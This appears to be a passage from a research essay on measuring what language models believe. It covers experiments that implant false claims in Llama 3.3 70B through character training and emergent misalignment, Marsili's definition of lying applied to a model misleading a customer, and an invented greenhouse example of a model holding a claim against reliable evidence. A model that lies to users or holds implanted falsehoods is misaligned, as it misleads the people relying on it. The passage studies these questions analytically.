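The researchers wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also tested whether the model relied on the claim when reasoning about something else. They used a probe to measure how far training had moved the model's representation of the false claims toward that of true statements, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

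| Training | Defended the claim | Relied on it in later reasoning | Movement toward "true" on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

Character training produced about as much resistance as emergent misalignment, but less than half the internal movement. The comparison is imperfect because the misaligned model faced different false claims, and its probe figure covers only the claims about historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text. Still, a researcher who had only the first column could easily conclude that the two models had absorbed their falsehoods equally deeply.

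Tests should cover more than conversation, because a habit of defending a claim shouldn't by itself lead a model to use the claim when writing a program or planning a purchase. The character-trained model relied on its false claims in 70% of the reasoning tests, which seems like more than a habit of arguing. But the prompt in those tests told it which figure to play, so it may have been reasoning in character. Repeating the tests without that prompt would help show whether the claims had spread beyond the role.

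Such tests can't prove that nothing is hidden, but they can make mere habit a less plausible explanation, just as the tests of implanted facts made pretending less plausible.

### Lying

Some judgments seem to need a plain yes or no. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* explains that philosophers typically define a lie as an explicit assertion of something the speaker believes to be false. If a model tells a customer that a product is safe, investigators will want to know whether it believed otherwise. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* likewise points out that in deception research, whether a false statement is strategic depends on what the model believes. A profile with four percentages may seem to avoid the question.

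In another article, Marsili argues that lying doesn't require outright disbelief. A lie is an assertion that the speaker considers more likely to be false than true, and the blame depends on how insincere it is. A used-car seller who says the gearbox is fine but thinks it has a 60% chance of failing is lying, and the lie is more serious if the seller is certain it will fail.

The same definition can apply to a model. If a model gives a claim a probability of 30% and asserts it anyway, the assertion is a lie on Marsili's account, but not for someone who counts only probabilities below 10% as disbelief. A graded measure can therefore support judgments about lying and distinguish worse cases from milder ones.

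This only partly answers the objection, because Marsili's definition still draws a line at one half. The reply shows that yes-or-no judgments can rest on a graded measurement, but not that we can do without them. The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because it depends on the probability at the moment of the assertion, and models' apparent beliefs shift with context much more than people's do. If a model gives a claim a probability of 30% in a laboratory test but 70% in the conversation with the customer, the test result is poor evidence that it lied. Unstable beliefs make an accusation of lying harder to support, which is a good reason to record stability alongside probability.

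On the role-play view, Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot can neither state a falsehood in good faith nor deliberately deceive anyone, although it can play a character who does either. The question therefore doesn't arise in this form. To learn how the product came to mislead people, investigators would have to ask what made that character likely to appear.

### Two claims with the same probability

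A hypothetical model controls the heating in a greenhouse. It gives a 90% probability to the claim that the lavender will survive a frost, and the same probability to the claim that the rosemary will. Researchers then run four tests on each claim many times. All the numbers here are invented.

| Test | Lavender | Rosemary |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer when the question is reworded | 95% | 90% |
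| Keeps its answer when a user says only "I doubt it" | 40% | 98% |
| Gives up its answer when shown a reliable label saying the variety is not hardy | 90% | 12% |
| Leaves the heating off on a frosty night when only that plant is inside | 55% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

The claims about lavender and rosemary have the same probability and the same average, but the model treats them very differently. It drops the lavender claim in 60% of cases when a user merely expresses doubt, and acts on it only about half the time. It keeps the rosemary claim in the face of almost everything, including the label.

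If both plants are hardy, the rosemary claim is safer to rely on, because a nervous user is unlikely to talk the model out of it. If neither is hardy, the rosemary is in more danger, because the model usually leaves the heating off and in 88% of cases would keep its answer even after seeing the label. The gardener needs to know which row is the problem, which the 70% average doesn't show.

The average also depends on whether giving way to a reliable label counts as a good result. It does in the table, because a reasonable believer would give way. A researcher who defines firmness as resistance alone would count it as a failure. Averaging the first two rows with the share of answers that survive the label gives 48% for lavender and 92% for rosemary, whereas the two tie under the table's scoring.

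Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that a gap as wide as the one in the heating row would be unusual in the most capable models, whose decisions mostly followed from a single degree of belief. We can't draw the same conclusion about the two rows above it, because Smolin and Wilder didn't test how their models responded to doubt or to new evidence.

Someone who still wants a yes-or-no answer can take it from the row that matters to them. Someone predicting the heating bill can reasonably say that the model believes the rosemary will survive. Even for this purpose, it is doubtful that the model believes the lavender will survive, since it acts on that claim only slightly more often than not.
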